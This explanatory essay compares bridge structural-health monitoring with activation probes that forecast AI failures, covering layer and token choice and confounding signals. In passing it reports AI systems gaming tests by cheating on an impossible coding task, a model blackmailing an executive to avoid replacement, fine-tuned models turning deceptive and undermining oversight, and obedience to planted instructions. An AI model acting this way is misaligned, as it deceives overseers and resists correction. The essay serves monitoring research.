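Resampling is too slow for live monitoring. For the largest model, resampling for a single behaviour could take 40 hours on four graphics processors. But resampling gives researchers labels that bridge engineers can't get, because engineers can't test the same girder ten times from the same crack. Kortukov and colleagues used these labels to train linear probes, which estimated the chance of a behaviour from the activations alone.

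The probes predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour. Their probability estimates were off by 10 to 20 percentage points for refusals, flattering the user, and obeying instructions planted in the input, and by 20 to 30 points for multiple-choice questions about traits such as wealth-seeking. Some of this error comes from the labels. When the true chance is one half, a label based on ten completions would differ from even a perfect probe's estimate by about 12 points on average.

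The probes beat both random guesses and the dataset average, but these are weak baselines. Some prompts draw compliance far more often than others, so a probe could score well by identifying the prompt without using the reasoning. Comparing the probes with the average for each prompt would be a better test, because it would show how much they learn from the reasoning itself.

### Detecting the past and predicting the future

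Kortukov and colleagues also trained a second set of probes in the same way, but only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. Developers usually build deception probes similarly, from finished examples. The second set worked as well as the first on final answers but was much worse at predicting the outcome from earlier sentences. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning.

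Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models have separate activation patterns for behaviour that is already in the text (detection features) and behaviour that is likely to follow (prediction features). If this holds for deception, which they did not test, a probe trained on finished lies might give little or no warning of the next one. That would fit what Hollinsworth and colleagues saw when they monitored an agent, because the probe's score crossed the threshold at the step where the agent began its secret task.

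Chan and colleagues found that probes trained on complete chains of thought predicted distant outcomes even better than probes trained specifically to predict them. This seems to contradict the previous result, but a complete chain of thought still comes before the answer, so those probes had also learned to predict. The two results agree if what matters is whether the training examples come from before or after the behaviour.

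A developer who wants warning of a failure should label the moments before it as well as the failure itself. This may require many completions when failures are rare. If one completion in 10,000 goes wrong, sampling ten per sentence will almost always give a label of zero.

Kortukov and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose what the model wrote. The model generated ten candidates for each sentence, and the researchers kept the one for which a slightly larger probe predicted the lowest chance of the unwanted behaviour. In one model, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70% to 29%. The effect was smaller elsewhere, and in another model obedience to planted instructions fell only from 79% to 73%. This is good evidence that the forecasts contain information about what the model will do next, and that they come early enough for software to use.

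### Forecasts from the visible text

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, found that a model's written reasoning also contains more information about its future behavior than an ordinary reader can extract. They retrained a copy of the model under study to read one complete run, including the prompt, reasoning and answer, and output a forecast. In one task, the copy forecast how often the original model would give the same answer if run again.

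The forecasts were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecaster puts all the cases in the right order and 0 if the order is random. The trained forecaster scored 0.74 on runs by a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same text without special training, scored 0.22 and 0.27. The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of their computing power.

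The forecaster starts from the original model's weights, so it isn't a purely behavioural method, although it does not read that model's activations. When Levy and colleagues started from random weights instead, the score on a second model fell from 0.57 to 0.48. Leaving out the reasoning lowered it further, to 0.32. When they left the copied model unchanged and trained only a small network on its activations, which is close to what a probe does, the score was 0.48.

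A text monitor may predict failure less accurately than a probe because it was not trained on the reasoning of the model it monitors. The classifier in Chan and colleagues' experiment had that training and still did worse than the probe, but it was a small model trained on limited data. A fair comparison would train a probe and a large text forecaster on the same runs and test them on the same failures.

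Levy and colleagues forecast how consistent an answer would be, not misconduct, and their forecaster generalized poorly. On one set of logic puzzles it had not trained on, it scored 0.005, no better than chance, until it was trained further on them. Forecasts of consistency could still help an operator decide which answers to check.

### Seconds before a robot fails

In robotics, researchers can record when a failure happens as well as whether it happens. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it in a simulator on five household-style tasks. When they covered part of the image with a black rectangle, its success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

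They recorded one set of activations at each step and trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. On failed runs with the rectangle, the probe distinguished the final 15 steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A monitor that instead measured how much the robot's movements changed when the image shifted slightly, without using the activations, scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

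On another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the same probe scored only 0.352. This measure is the probe's average precision as an evaluator lowers the alarm threshold to catch more of the true cases. A perfect probe scores 1, and a random one scores the share of true cases in the data, which is small when those cases are rare.

AUROC and the precision-recall score differ so much because few steps are close to a failure. Mahato and Ren's weakest monitor was only slightly better than chance and had a precision-recall score of 0.035, so the share of steps close to a failure was probably around 3%. At a base rate that low, a false-positive rate of 5% produces more false alarms than true ones. AUROC barely reflects this because it compares one true case with one false case at a time, regardless of how many more false cases there are. A precision-recall score of 0.352 is still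 about ten times better than chance.

When the disturbance was a shifted camera image instead of a black rectangle, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 and the area under its precision-recall curve fell to 0.062, so only a little of what it had learned carried over. Monitors often lose accuracy on new data. The original score was also inflated, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations separate the two kinds of step in hindsight.

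The probe raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run when the image was undisturbed. A few may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs, but if an operator stopped the robot at each warning, it would rarely finish a task.

The real lead time may also be shorter than 15 steps. A run counted as stalled when the robot had made almost no progress towards its target over 25 steps. For this kind of failure, all 15 steps fall after the stall began, so the probe could have scored well by recognising that the robot was already stuck. Dropping an object would be a better test because it happens at a definite moment. Mahato and Ren recommend checking the recorded failure times by hand before drawing conclusions about lead time.

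### A stress-like signal before cheating

A general sign of strain would be more useful than a separate probe for each kind of failure. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a candidate in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the full paper of the same title, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left a direction for each one that they call an emotion vector. Anthropic stresses that these findings are not evidence that the model feels anything.

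In one experiment, the model had to complete a programming task within a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. The "desperate" vector's activation was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It fell once the shortcut had passed.

Artificially strengthening the vector made the model cheat more often, so the vector seems to be a cause of cheating as well as a sign of it. The best argument for watching the vector is that the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical in some of these runs, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed the pressure.

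The rise after each failed attempt is the most interesting part because it comes before the cheating, while the spike comes when the model is already considering the shortcut. But developers can count failed attempts without looking inside the model, and that count might give just as much warning. To test whether the vector adds anything, researchers would have to compare runs with the same number of failures and check whether the vector's activation was higher beforehand in the runs that ended in cheating.

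False alarms are another difficulty. In one test, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. During that test, the vector also responded to desperate-sounding emails that other people had written. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the passage the model is processing rather than a lasting state. A model helping a user who faces eviction might well set off the same alarm as one about to cheat. Anthropic proposes using the vectors as an early warning but gives no false-positive rate or recall for it.

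The vectors give a little warning of a reply's tone. In eight test conversations, their values at the last token before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their average values over the first 20 tokens of the reply. For values measured slightly earlier, at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59. But these results only show that one internal measurement can predict another, and they cover only about a sentence of the reply.

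### Warning signs across training

A fault can also develop during training, and a warning then could keep it from reaching users. When developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on new examples, narrow faults in those examples can have broad effects. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. The one that stood out responds mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they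 named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

The researchers then fine-tuned a series of models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad examples. When 5% were bad, the toxic-persona feature was already clearly more active, but the score on tests for misbehaviour was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared in the tests only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for computer code.

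OpenAI's researchers suggest using such features for early warning, but "early" here refers to the share of bad data, not to time. The models with 5% and 75% bad data were separate models, and the experiment doesn't show that the first would have gone on to misbehave. Similarly, a beam's slight bending under a light load is worth measuring, but the beam can carry that load indefinitely, even if a heavier load would break another like it.

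Another of their results is closer to what a developer needs, because the toxic-persona feature picked up a problem that the main test for misbehaviour missed. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on that test, yet the feature was more active in it. Other tests found that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it. Without those prompts, they could still get the toxic persona to rank among the 100 features that increased most, but someone would have had to recognise it as the dangerous one.

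A forecast made before training begins would give more time to act. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied directions in a model's activations for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activations for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it. They found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a direction, the more of that trait it showed afterwards. They could also estimate this movement before training by measuring how much further the training examples lay along the direction than the model's own replies to the same prompts.

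This method is the most like crack-growth prediction because it uses a measured load to estimate damage that hasn't happened yet. It has no equivalent of the constants C and m, which an engineer can measure on a small sample and apply to a whole girder. A developer has to fit the relationship between data and behaviour again for each model and trait, and can't measure a direction for a trait that nobody thought to define. But the developer can act on the forecast just by removing the bad examples.

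### How much warning there is

The table compares the warning times, assuming that a model writes 50 tokens a second, that a sentence averages 20 tokens, and that the robot takes five steps a second.

| Signal | What it forecasts | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Measured crack in the example girder | Fracture | About 8 years |
| Probe on the prompt | Refusal or a format error | The length of the response, often under a minute |
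| Probe on the reasoning | An unsafe answer | Up to 50 sentences, or about 20 seconds |
| Probe on the robot model | A logged failure | Up to 15 steps, or 3 seconds |
| Persona vectors on training data | A trait after fine-tuning | The length of the training run, often hours or days |

Structures give long warnings when damage builds up gradually and a sensor can detect it early. At Brandenburg, sensors recorded wires snapping for 11 months before the demolition, but the frequencies of the I-40 bridge changed clearly only after the last cut. A single response from a language model has little time for anything to build up.

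Twenty seconds is plenty of time for software to have the model write a different sentence, as Kortukov and colleagues' system did, but too short for a human reviewer. An operator who relies on human reviewers would have to hold back the model's answer or action until the review is finished, which would give reviewers the time they need but make users wait.

The AI forecasts also don't predict when a failure will occur. Engineers can use the Paris law to estimate how many more truck crossings a girder can withstand, so a manager can schedule the repair. A probe estimates whether a response will end badly, but not at which word or action the harm will occur. This matters for an agent that works for hours, because an alarm at step 10 might refer to a failure at step 11 or step 500.

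Researchers could measure how early a probe detects a coming failure with the data they already collect. For each failure, they would count the steps between the first alarm and the point at which the harm became irreversible, such as when an agent sent an email. They would set the alarm threshold so that it rarely interrupts harmless runs. A probe that catches 60% of failures ten steps ahead may be more useful than one that catches 95% as they happen.

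## Where to put the sensors

Where a monitor takes its measurements affects whether it gives a warning and how early. Engineers choose positions on a structure, while AI developers choose which of a model's layers and tokens to probe. A probe at the wrong layer or token may detect nothing.

### Effective independence

Engineers usually start by listing every place a sensor could go, then look for the best subset. *Emerging Trends in Optimal Structural Health Monitoring System Design* (Barthorpe and Worden, 2020) gives the example of an aircraft wing with 36 candidate positions, where there are 1.95 million ways to place six sensors. With 1,000 candidates, there are more than 10¹⁵ ways to place six sensors, too many to try one by one.

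The problem is most pressing in space. Kammer and Triller (1992) point out that engineers on the ground can cover a structure with sensors and move any that turn out to be useless. On a space station, weight and cost limit the number of sensors, and moving them after launch may be impossible.

To compare subsets without trying them, engineers need a measure of how informative each one would be. A structure vibrates in several shapes at once, and each sensor picks up a mixture of them:

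u = Φq + v

Here u is the list of readings, q is how strongly each shape is vibrating at that moment, and v is noise. Φ is a table with one row per sensor and one column per shape, and each entry is how far that point moves in that shape. The Fisher information matrix measures how much the readings reveal about the unknown q. If the noise is independent from sensor to sensor and always has variance σ², the matrix is

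Q = ΦᵀΦ/σ²

The inverse of Q gives the variances and covariances of the errors in the best estimate of q. With two shapes, the region of uncertainty around that estimate is an ellipse, and its area is proportional to 1/√(det Q), so a good layout has a large determinant. The noise level is the same for every layout, so engineers can compare layouts using A = ΦᵀΦ alone.

In 1991 Daniel Kammer published a shortcut called effective independence. It starts with a sensor at every candidate position and gives each position the score

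Eᵢ = φᵢA⁻¹φᵢᵀ

where φᵢ is that position's row of Φ. Glassburn and Smith, in *Evaluation of Sensor Placement Algorithms for On-Orbit Identification of Space Platforms*, explain how to read the scores, which lie between 0 and 1. A position with a score of 0 adds no independent information, and one with a score of 1 is indispensable. Removing position i multiplies the determinant of A by 1 − Eᵢ, so the engineer deletes the position with the lowest score, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until only the permitted number of sensors remains. Kammer and Triller went from 40 candidates to 10 sensors in 30 rounds.

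The entries of Φ come from a computer model of the undamaged structure, so an engineer can choose the sensor positions before construction, without any examples of the structure failing.

### A beam with four candidate positions

Suppose a beam rests on supports at both ends. Its first vibration shape is a single arch, sin(πx/L), where x is the distance along the beam and L is its length. Its second is an S, sin(2πx/L). There are two sensors and four candidate positions for them.

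| Position along the beam | Movement in shape 1 | Movement in shape 2 | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.33 | deleted | |
| One quarter | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | deleted |
| Three quarters | 0.71 | −1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first round, the diagonal entries of A are the sums of the squares in the two movement columns, 2.25 and 2.75. The off-diagonal entry is the sum of the products of the two columns, 0.43. The determinant is 2.25 × 2.75 − 0.43² = 6. For a position that moves by a in the first shape and b in the second, the score works out as

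E = (2.75a² − 2 × 0.43ab + 2.25b²)/6

which is 0.33 for the position at one sixth. That is the lowest score, so the engineer deletes it, and the determinant falls by a third to 4. In the second round the middle has the lowest score, 0.50. Deleting it halves the determinant to 2 and leaves sensors at the two quarter points.

A sensor in the middle of the beam would pick up the first shape well, because the beam moves most there, but it would miss the second, in which the middle doesn't move. Deleting positions one at a time doesn't always find the best subset, but it does here. The quarter points have the largest determinant of all six possible pairs. The worst pair is one sixth and one quarter, with a determinant of 0.013. These two points move in nearly the same proportions in both shapes, so the second sensor adds little to the first, and the ellipse of uncertainty is about 13 times as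 large as with the best pair.

Both remaining sensors have a score of 1, so if either breaks, the other can't separate the two shapes. Keeping the middle sensor as well would solve this, because any two of the three can separate the shapes. Barthorpe and Worden note that engineers need at least as many sensors as shapes and may add more in case some fail.

Effective independence has done fairly well in comparisons of placement methods, but those comparisons partly rely on a measure that favours it. Glassburn and Smith compared four methods using measurements from a NASA truss with 96 accelerometers. Effective independence came second overall and first on the determinant of the Fisher matrix, the quantity it tries to preserve. Another method put every sensor at the free end, where the truss moves most, and could not distinguish the first pair of bending shapes from the second. Greco and Marano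 (2019), in *Optimum Topological Configurations of Sensor Networks*, applied six methods to computer models of two broadcasting towers and got very different layouts. They judged effective independence the most robust to noise, but they also measured robustness by the determinant.

### Placement by uncertainty and by cost

Information entropy is a more general measure of the uncertainty that remains after taking the measurements. If the errors are normally distributed, it is

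H = constant − ½ ln(det Q)

so the layout with the largest determinant also has the lowest entropy. For the beam, putting the sensors at the two quarter points instead of at one quarter and the middle doubles the determinant and lowers the entropy by ½ ln 2, or 0.35. Barthorpe and Worden report that with large datasets the entropy depends on the determinant in this way. The two approaches can differ when there is little data and the engineer already knows something. If earlier tests have pinned down one unknown, entropy favours sensors that reduce the uncertainty about the others.

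Glassburn and Smith warn that a sensor layout that measures vibration well may still be poor at detecting damage. *On Model- and Data-based Approaches to Structural Health Monitoring* (Barthorpe, 2010) describes a version of effective independence aimed at particular faults. It replaces Φ with a table of how much the shape at each position would change if a given part were damaged. A position gets a high score if it helps to identify which part is damaged.

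That still treats all faults as equally important. Suppose a bridge owner has one sensor and is worried about two faults. A crack has a 1% chance of occurring and costs $10 million if missed. A worn bearing has a 5% chance and costs $100,000 if missed. At position A the sensor would detect 60% of cracks and 90% of worn bearings, and at position B it would detect 90% of cracks and 30% of worn bearings, with equally many false alarms. Position A detects 85% of all faults and position B only 40%. But the expected cost of missed faults is $40,500 at A, nearly all of it from cracks, and $13,500 at B, so the owner should choose B.

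Engineers can compare whole layouts in the same way, by calculating the value of information for each. *Value of information from vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2021) compares layouts of 12 and 24 accelerometers on a simulated bridge that corrodes in two places. In the simulation, failure of the bridge costs €10 million and a repair costs €35,000.

The best alarm threshold may also depend on the sensor's position. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the threshold with the lowest expected total cost varied from sensor to sensor. An owner who compares positions using a single threshold could reject a good position because the threshold doesn't suit it.

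### Which layer to read

For a 32-layer model and a 1,000-token reply, a developer can choose among 32,000 lists of activations, one per layer for each token. In most language models, each layer adds its results to the list it receives instead of replacing it, and a probe can read either this running total or the output of one part of the layer. It can also read the features a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations.

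In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They compared several evenly spaced layers and found that the one about 75% of the way through the model was roughly the best. That seems a sensible place to start, because by a middle-to-late layer the model has processed the text but is not yet working only on choosing the next word.

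However, this isn't a general rule. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested every layer of two small, older models, GPT-2 and BERT, for signs of social bias. On the harder version of the task, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised the AUROC by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points. But in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, the best layer was the first or second. The bias in these texts was mostly in particular words, and information about words is strongest in early layers.

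A probe that scores well at a very early layer may be detecting something about the text rather than about the model. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) looked for signs that a model's answers to physics questions were sensitive to shortcuts. The probe did best at the 44th of 64 layers in a DeepSeek model (AUROC 0.703) and at layer 0 in a Llama model (AUROC 0.702). Layer 0 holds the tokens before any processing, so a monitor that sees only the text could presumably do as well. The paper therefore does not claim that its probe can monitor Llama.

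A developer who has decided on a false-positive rate should compare positions by their recall at that rate, not by AUROC alone. One of that study's comparison methods, which used no activations, had a similar AUROC of 0.705. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it missed 86% of the cases it was meant to catch, while flagging one case in ten at random would have missed 90%.

A developer can combine several layers instead of choosing one, but performance depends on how they are combined. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared ways of detecting harmful requests. A method that averaged its scores over all layers, giving uninformative layers the same weight as informative ones, had an AUROC of 0.65. A mass-mean probe, which uses the same kind of direction but reads a single layer, scored 0.741. Training the weights instead raised the AUROC to 0.806.

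Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, avoided having to choose a layer by training a small probe on each of several layers and then training a final stage to weigh the results. This worked as well as the best single layer or slightly better. It also provides some redundancy. A probe doesn't wear out as a sensor on a bridge does, but the signal in its layer may be weaker for a new kind of text, and another layer might still carry it.

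### Which tokens to read

A probe gives a score for each token, but an operator usually needs one score for the whole text. The simplest options are the last token's score, the average and the maximum. Suppose a 500-token reply contains a five-token lie that scores 0.9 on each token, while every other token scores 0.1. The average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 of an honest reply. The maximum is 0.9, but an honest reply with a single stray score of 0.9 has the same maximum. The last token's score is useful only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token.

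Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared these choices on seven reasoning models, using probes to predict from the prompt and the chain of thought whether the final response would be harmful. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for max pooling. The last-token probe's score also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token it read.

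Tillman and Mossing found the reverse for ordinary probes, which did worse with the maximum over tokens than with the last token alone. The two results may be compatible, because Tillman and Mossing took the maximum of each raw activation separately. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, so its highest value over a text is not very informative. Chrabąszcz and colleagues first passed each token's activations through a small trained network, then took the maximum of its outputs. Max pooling did help Tillman and Mossing's probes a great deal when they used sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to have individual meanings. The exception was the sentiment of film reviews, where most of the signal seemed to be in the last token.

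Another option is to make the signal appear where the probe reads. In what Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing, the monitor adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and the probe reads the last token before the model would answer. Engineers do something similar when they shake a bridge with a machine instead of waiting for traffic. Prompted probing was broadly the best method when there were few labelled examples. In four tests on new kinds of text, such as training on English and testing on other languages, it always matched or beat an ordinary last-token probe, while probes on sparse autoencoder features were sometimes worse.

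The disadvantage is that the model has to process the text again. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model which had learned to hide its misbehaviour might treat the question as a cue to hide it. An ordinary probe gives no such cue, because it only reads activations that the model has computed anyway.

The best place in the text to take a reading depends on the failure, just as the best place for a sensor on a bridge depends on the fault. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tracked the probe's score through the chain of thought and trained a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, such as its trend and how much it fluctuated. The first 5% of the reasoning was enough to get nearly the best result for wrong answers to mathematics problems, but predictions of harmful responses kept improving as the model wrote more.

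The curve helped most where the original probe was weak. The tests for harmful responses covered 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe had an AUROC below 70%, using the curve raised it by an average of 21.7 points. Some of those probes had done worse than guessing, with one scoring 31%, so reversing their scores would have produced part of the gain without the curve.

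### Choosing a position by chance

Structural engineers ration sensors, but AI developers have little reason to, because they can access all the activations and reading another layer takes almost no extra compute. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, scanning every layer takes one run of the model and a few quick probe fits. However, developers have few labelled failures, and they need these to choose a position because no theory gives them an equivalent of Φ. The more positions they try on the same few failures, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one did well by chance.

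Suppose a developer has 20 harmful and 20 harmless transcripts for comparing positions, and that none of the probes has learned anything. Each probe's AUROC will be close to 0.5 but not exactly 0.5. With n₁ harmful and n₂ harmless cases, its standard deviation is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂))

which here is 0.092. A single useless probe has only a 1.5% chance of scoring 0.7 or more. If the developer tries 32 layers with three kinds of pooling each, there are 96 chances to be lucky. If the scores are independent, the probability that at least one reaches 0.7 is 1 − 0.985⁹⁶, or about 77%.

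| Positions tried | Expected best AUROC with 20 harmful and 20 harmless cases | Expected best AUROC with 200 of each | Chance of at least one score of 0.7 with 20 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 39% |
| 96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 77% |

The real risk is somewhat lower, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and chance tends to push their probes' scores in the same direction. Developers can also use this similarity to spot high scores that are due to chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used probes to try to detect from a model's activations whether it was being tested. In Gemma 3-4B, one of the models, 25 of the 33 layers scored below 0.5. Layer 13 scored 0.75, layer 14 scored 0.44 and layer 15 scored 0.72. A real signal would be unlikely to vanish in one layer and return in the next, so the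 peaks may well be chance. The paper used such peaks to decide which layers to alter in later experiments.

When the signal is strong, choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the results only slightly. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes at the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on one dataset for all three models, far higher than luck could produce. Across 24 tasks in *GateWatch* (2026), choosing each monitor's settings on the test data rather than on separate data raised average accuracy by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

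The effect can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studied models that analyse recordings of brain activity. When the researchers stopped using the test data to choose the layer, the best layer's score fell by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. An intermediate layer's apparent advantage over the model's final output disappeared in 9 of 36 comparisons and survived in 11 others.

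The remedy is to test the chosen position on cases that were not used to choose it. A useless probe that scored 0.73 by luck will probably fall back towards 0.5 on those cases. Structural engineers need to do the same kind of test, and Barthorpe and Worden complain that few of them have tested their sensor layouts on real structures.

But testing on fresh cases doesn't solve everything. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect violations of written rules, and they used separate cases for choosing the layer and for the final test. When they repeated the whole procedure with random weights in the probe, the best of 17 layers still gave an average AUROC of 0.71, where chance is 0.5.

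Luck in a small sample can't be the whole explanation, because random weights still scored 0.586 in a similar test on the sentiment of film reviews, which used 2,000 pairs of examples. More likely, violations and permitted cases differ in many ways, so a random direction often picks up some real difference, and choosing among layers finds the one where it does so best. The best random weights also did nearly as well as the probe on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The score of 0.71 therefore reflects a real difference, but it doesn't show that the probe has found anything specific to breaking rules. Sadhu and colleagues' probe scored 0.952, which is less impressive when compared with 0.71 instead of 0.5. Other researchers could make the same comparison by giving random weights as many positions to choose from as their probe had.

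Keeping separate cases for each step uses up labelled failures quickly. Sadhu and colleagues used 40% of their examples to fit the weights and 20% each to choose the layer, set the threshold and run the final test. With the same split, a developer with 100 labelled failures would have only 20 for the final test. If the test also included 20 harmless cases, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.9 could easily score from 0.8 to 1.

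*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation, which needs fewer examples. It splits the training examples into five parts, fits a probe on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The same examples are used both to fit the weights and to choose the layer, and the test cases are used for neither.

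Developers can also try fewer positions. If they choose three in advance, perhaps because those layers worked for a similar failure in a similar model, the best of three useless probes would on average score about 0.58 on the 20 harmful and 20 harmless transcripts, compared with 0.73 for the best of 96.

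## How changing conditions mislead monitors

A well-placed sensor can still mislead if something other than damage changes its reading. On a bridge, the cause is usually the weather. In a language model, it may be the subject of the conversation, the wording of a reply, or a role the user has asked the model to play.

### The Alamosa Canyon Bridge

In *Variability of Modal Parameters Measured on the Alamosa Canyon Bridge* (1997), Farrar, Doebling and colleagues tested a bridge in New Mexico over nine months. The bridge was out of active use, so they could assume that any change in its vibration had a cause other than deterioration. When they repeated a hammer test every two hours for 24 hours, the frequency of the first mode varied by about 5% as the temperature difference between the east and west sides of the deck changed.

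An engineer who saw a bridge's natural frequency fall by 5% might suspect that the bridge had lost a tenth of its stiffness. At the I-40 bridge, the final cut, almost through a girder, lowered the first frequency by 7%, while the three smaller cuts changed it by less than 2%. If the frequency had also varied each day as much as Alamosa Canyon's, a monitor that didn't account for temperature would have had to disregard changes of up to 5%, and would have missed the three smaller cuts. Even the final cut could have looked like a fall of only 2% if the engineers had taken the baseline when the frequency was at its daily low and the new reading when it was at its daily high.

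The size of the effect varies from bridge to bridge. Farrar and colleagues cite one set of bridges whose frequencies changed by no more than 0.5%, another structure whose frequencies changed by up to 10% over each year, and a third whose first frequency ranged from 2.3 to 2.8 cycles per second within days.

A correction based on simple physics can be wrong. Four parked cars added about 14% to the weight of one span, which should have lowered its frequencies by about 6.4%, but tests at similar times of day did not show that drop. Adjusting the readings for the weight of the cars would have introduced an error.

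### A year on the Z24 bridge

Nobody damaged the Alamosa Canyon Bridge, so measurements there could show only that weather can look like damage. In Switzerland, a European research project monitored the Z24, a concrete bridge over the motorway between Bern and Zurich, for almost a year and then damaged it on purpose. According to *Bridge Z24*, from the international structural monitoring society ISHMII, the bridge was in fairly good condition but stood in the way of new railway tracks.

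*One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* describes two ways temperature can change a bridge's vibration. It alters the stiffness of the material, and it can freeze the soil, which changes how firmly the ground holds the supports. The Z24's vibration frequencies changed gradually with temperature in mild weather and much more steeply below 0 °C. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) attributed the steeper change to the asphalt on the deck, which adds to the bridge's stiffness when frozen. A cold spell can therefore hide a crack, because frost stiffens the bridge and can offset the stiffness lost to damage.

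In 1998, engineers damaged the bridge in fifteen steps, which included letting a pier settle. *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* describes how they measured the vibration during the night after each step, with and without a shaker. Peeters and De Roeck had used data from the months before the damage to build models that predicted each frequency from the temperature, with a confidence interval. If a measured frequency fell outside its interval, something other than temperature had probably changed it. With this correction, they detected the damage, and other researchers have since detected it with several different methods.

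Data from the Z24 bridge is good evidence that engineers can distinguish the effects of damage from those of weather if they have most of a year of measurements from the undamaged structure. This would be harder on a bridge in ordinary service, because an engineer who updated the temperature model every year could include the effects of slow damage, such as corrosion, in the baseline.

### Correcting for temperature

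The most direct correction is to regress the frequency on temperature. The engineer records both while the structure is healthy and fits a line,

f = α + βT

where T is the temperature and α and β are constants. From then on, the monitor tests the residual, which is the measured frequency minus the one the line predicts.

Suppose a healthy bridge vibrates 5.00 times a second at 0 °C, that this frequency drops by 0.01 for every degree of warming, and that readings normally stay within 0.04 of the expected value. At 5 °C the expected value is 4.95, so a reading of 4.80 is 0.15 too low and sets off the alarm. A monitor without a thermometer would not flag that reading, because 4.80 is normal at 20 °C.

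Now suppose that below freezing the healthy frequency rises by 0.05 for every degree of cooling, so it reaches 5.25 at −5 °C. A line fitted only to data from milder weather predicts 5.05. If damage has lowered the frequency by 0.15, the reading is 5.10, and the damaged bridge appears slightly stiffer than it should be. The engineer needs to fit a second line for temperatures below freezing, using data from enough cold days.

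One thermometer may not be enough, since the daily swing in the Alamosa Canyon Bridge's natural frequency followed the temperature difference across its deck. *An experimental study of temperature effect on modal parameters* (1999) reproduced that swing with a linear model that used temperatures from more than one place and more than one time.

Engineers can also remove a trend that several frequencies share without measuring its cause. Suppose that at temperature T the first frequency is 5.00 − 0.01T and the second is 12.00 − 0.02T. The second minus twice the first is then 2.00 at every temperature. If a crack lowers the first by 0.10 and the second by 0.05, this difference rises to 2.15. With many frequencies, engineers can find such combinations by principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the healthy data vary most, so that they can exclude those directions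 from monitoring. Versions that allow for curved relationships suit a bridge like the Z24.

This method would miss a crack that lowered the first frequency by 0.05 and the second by 0.10. Warm weather changes the frequencies in the same proportions, so the difference would stay at 2.00.

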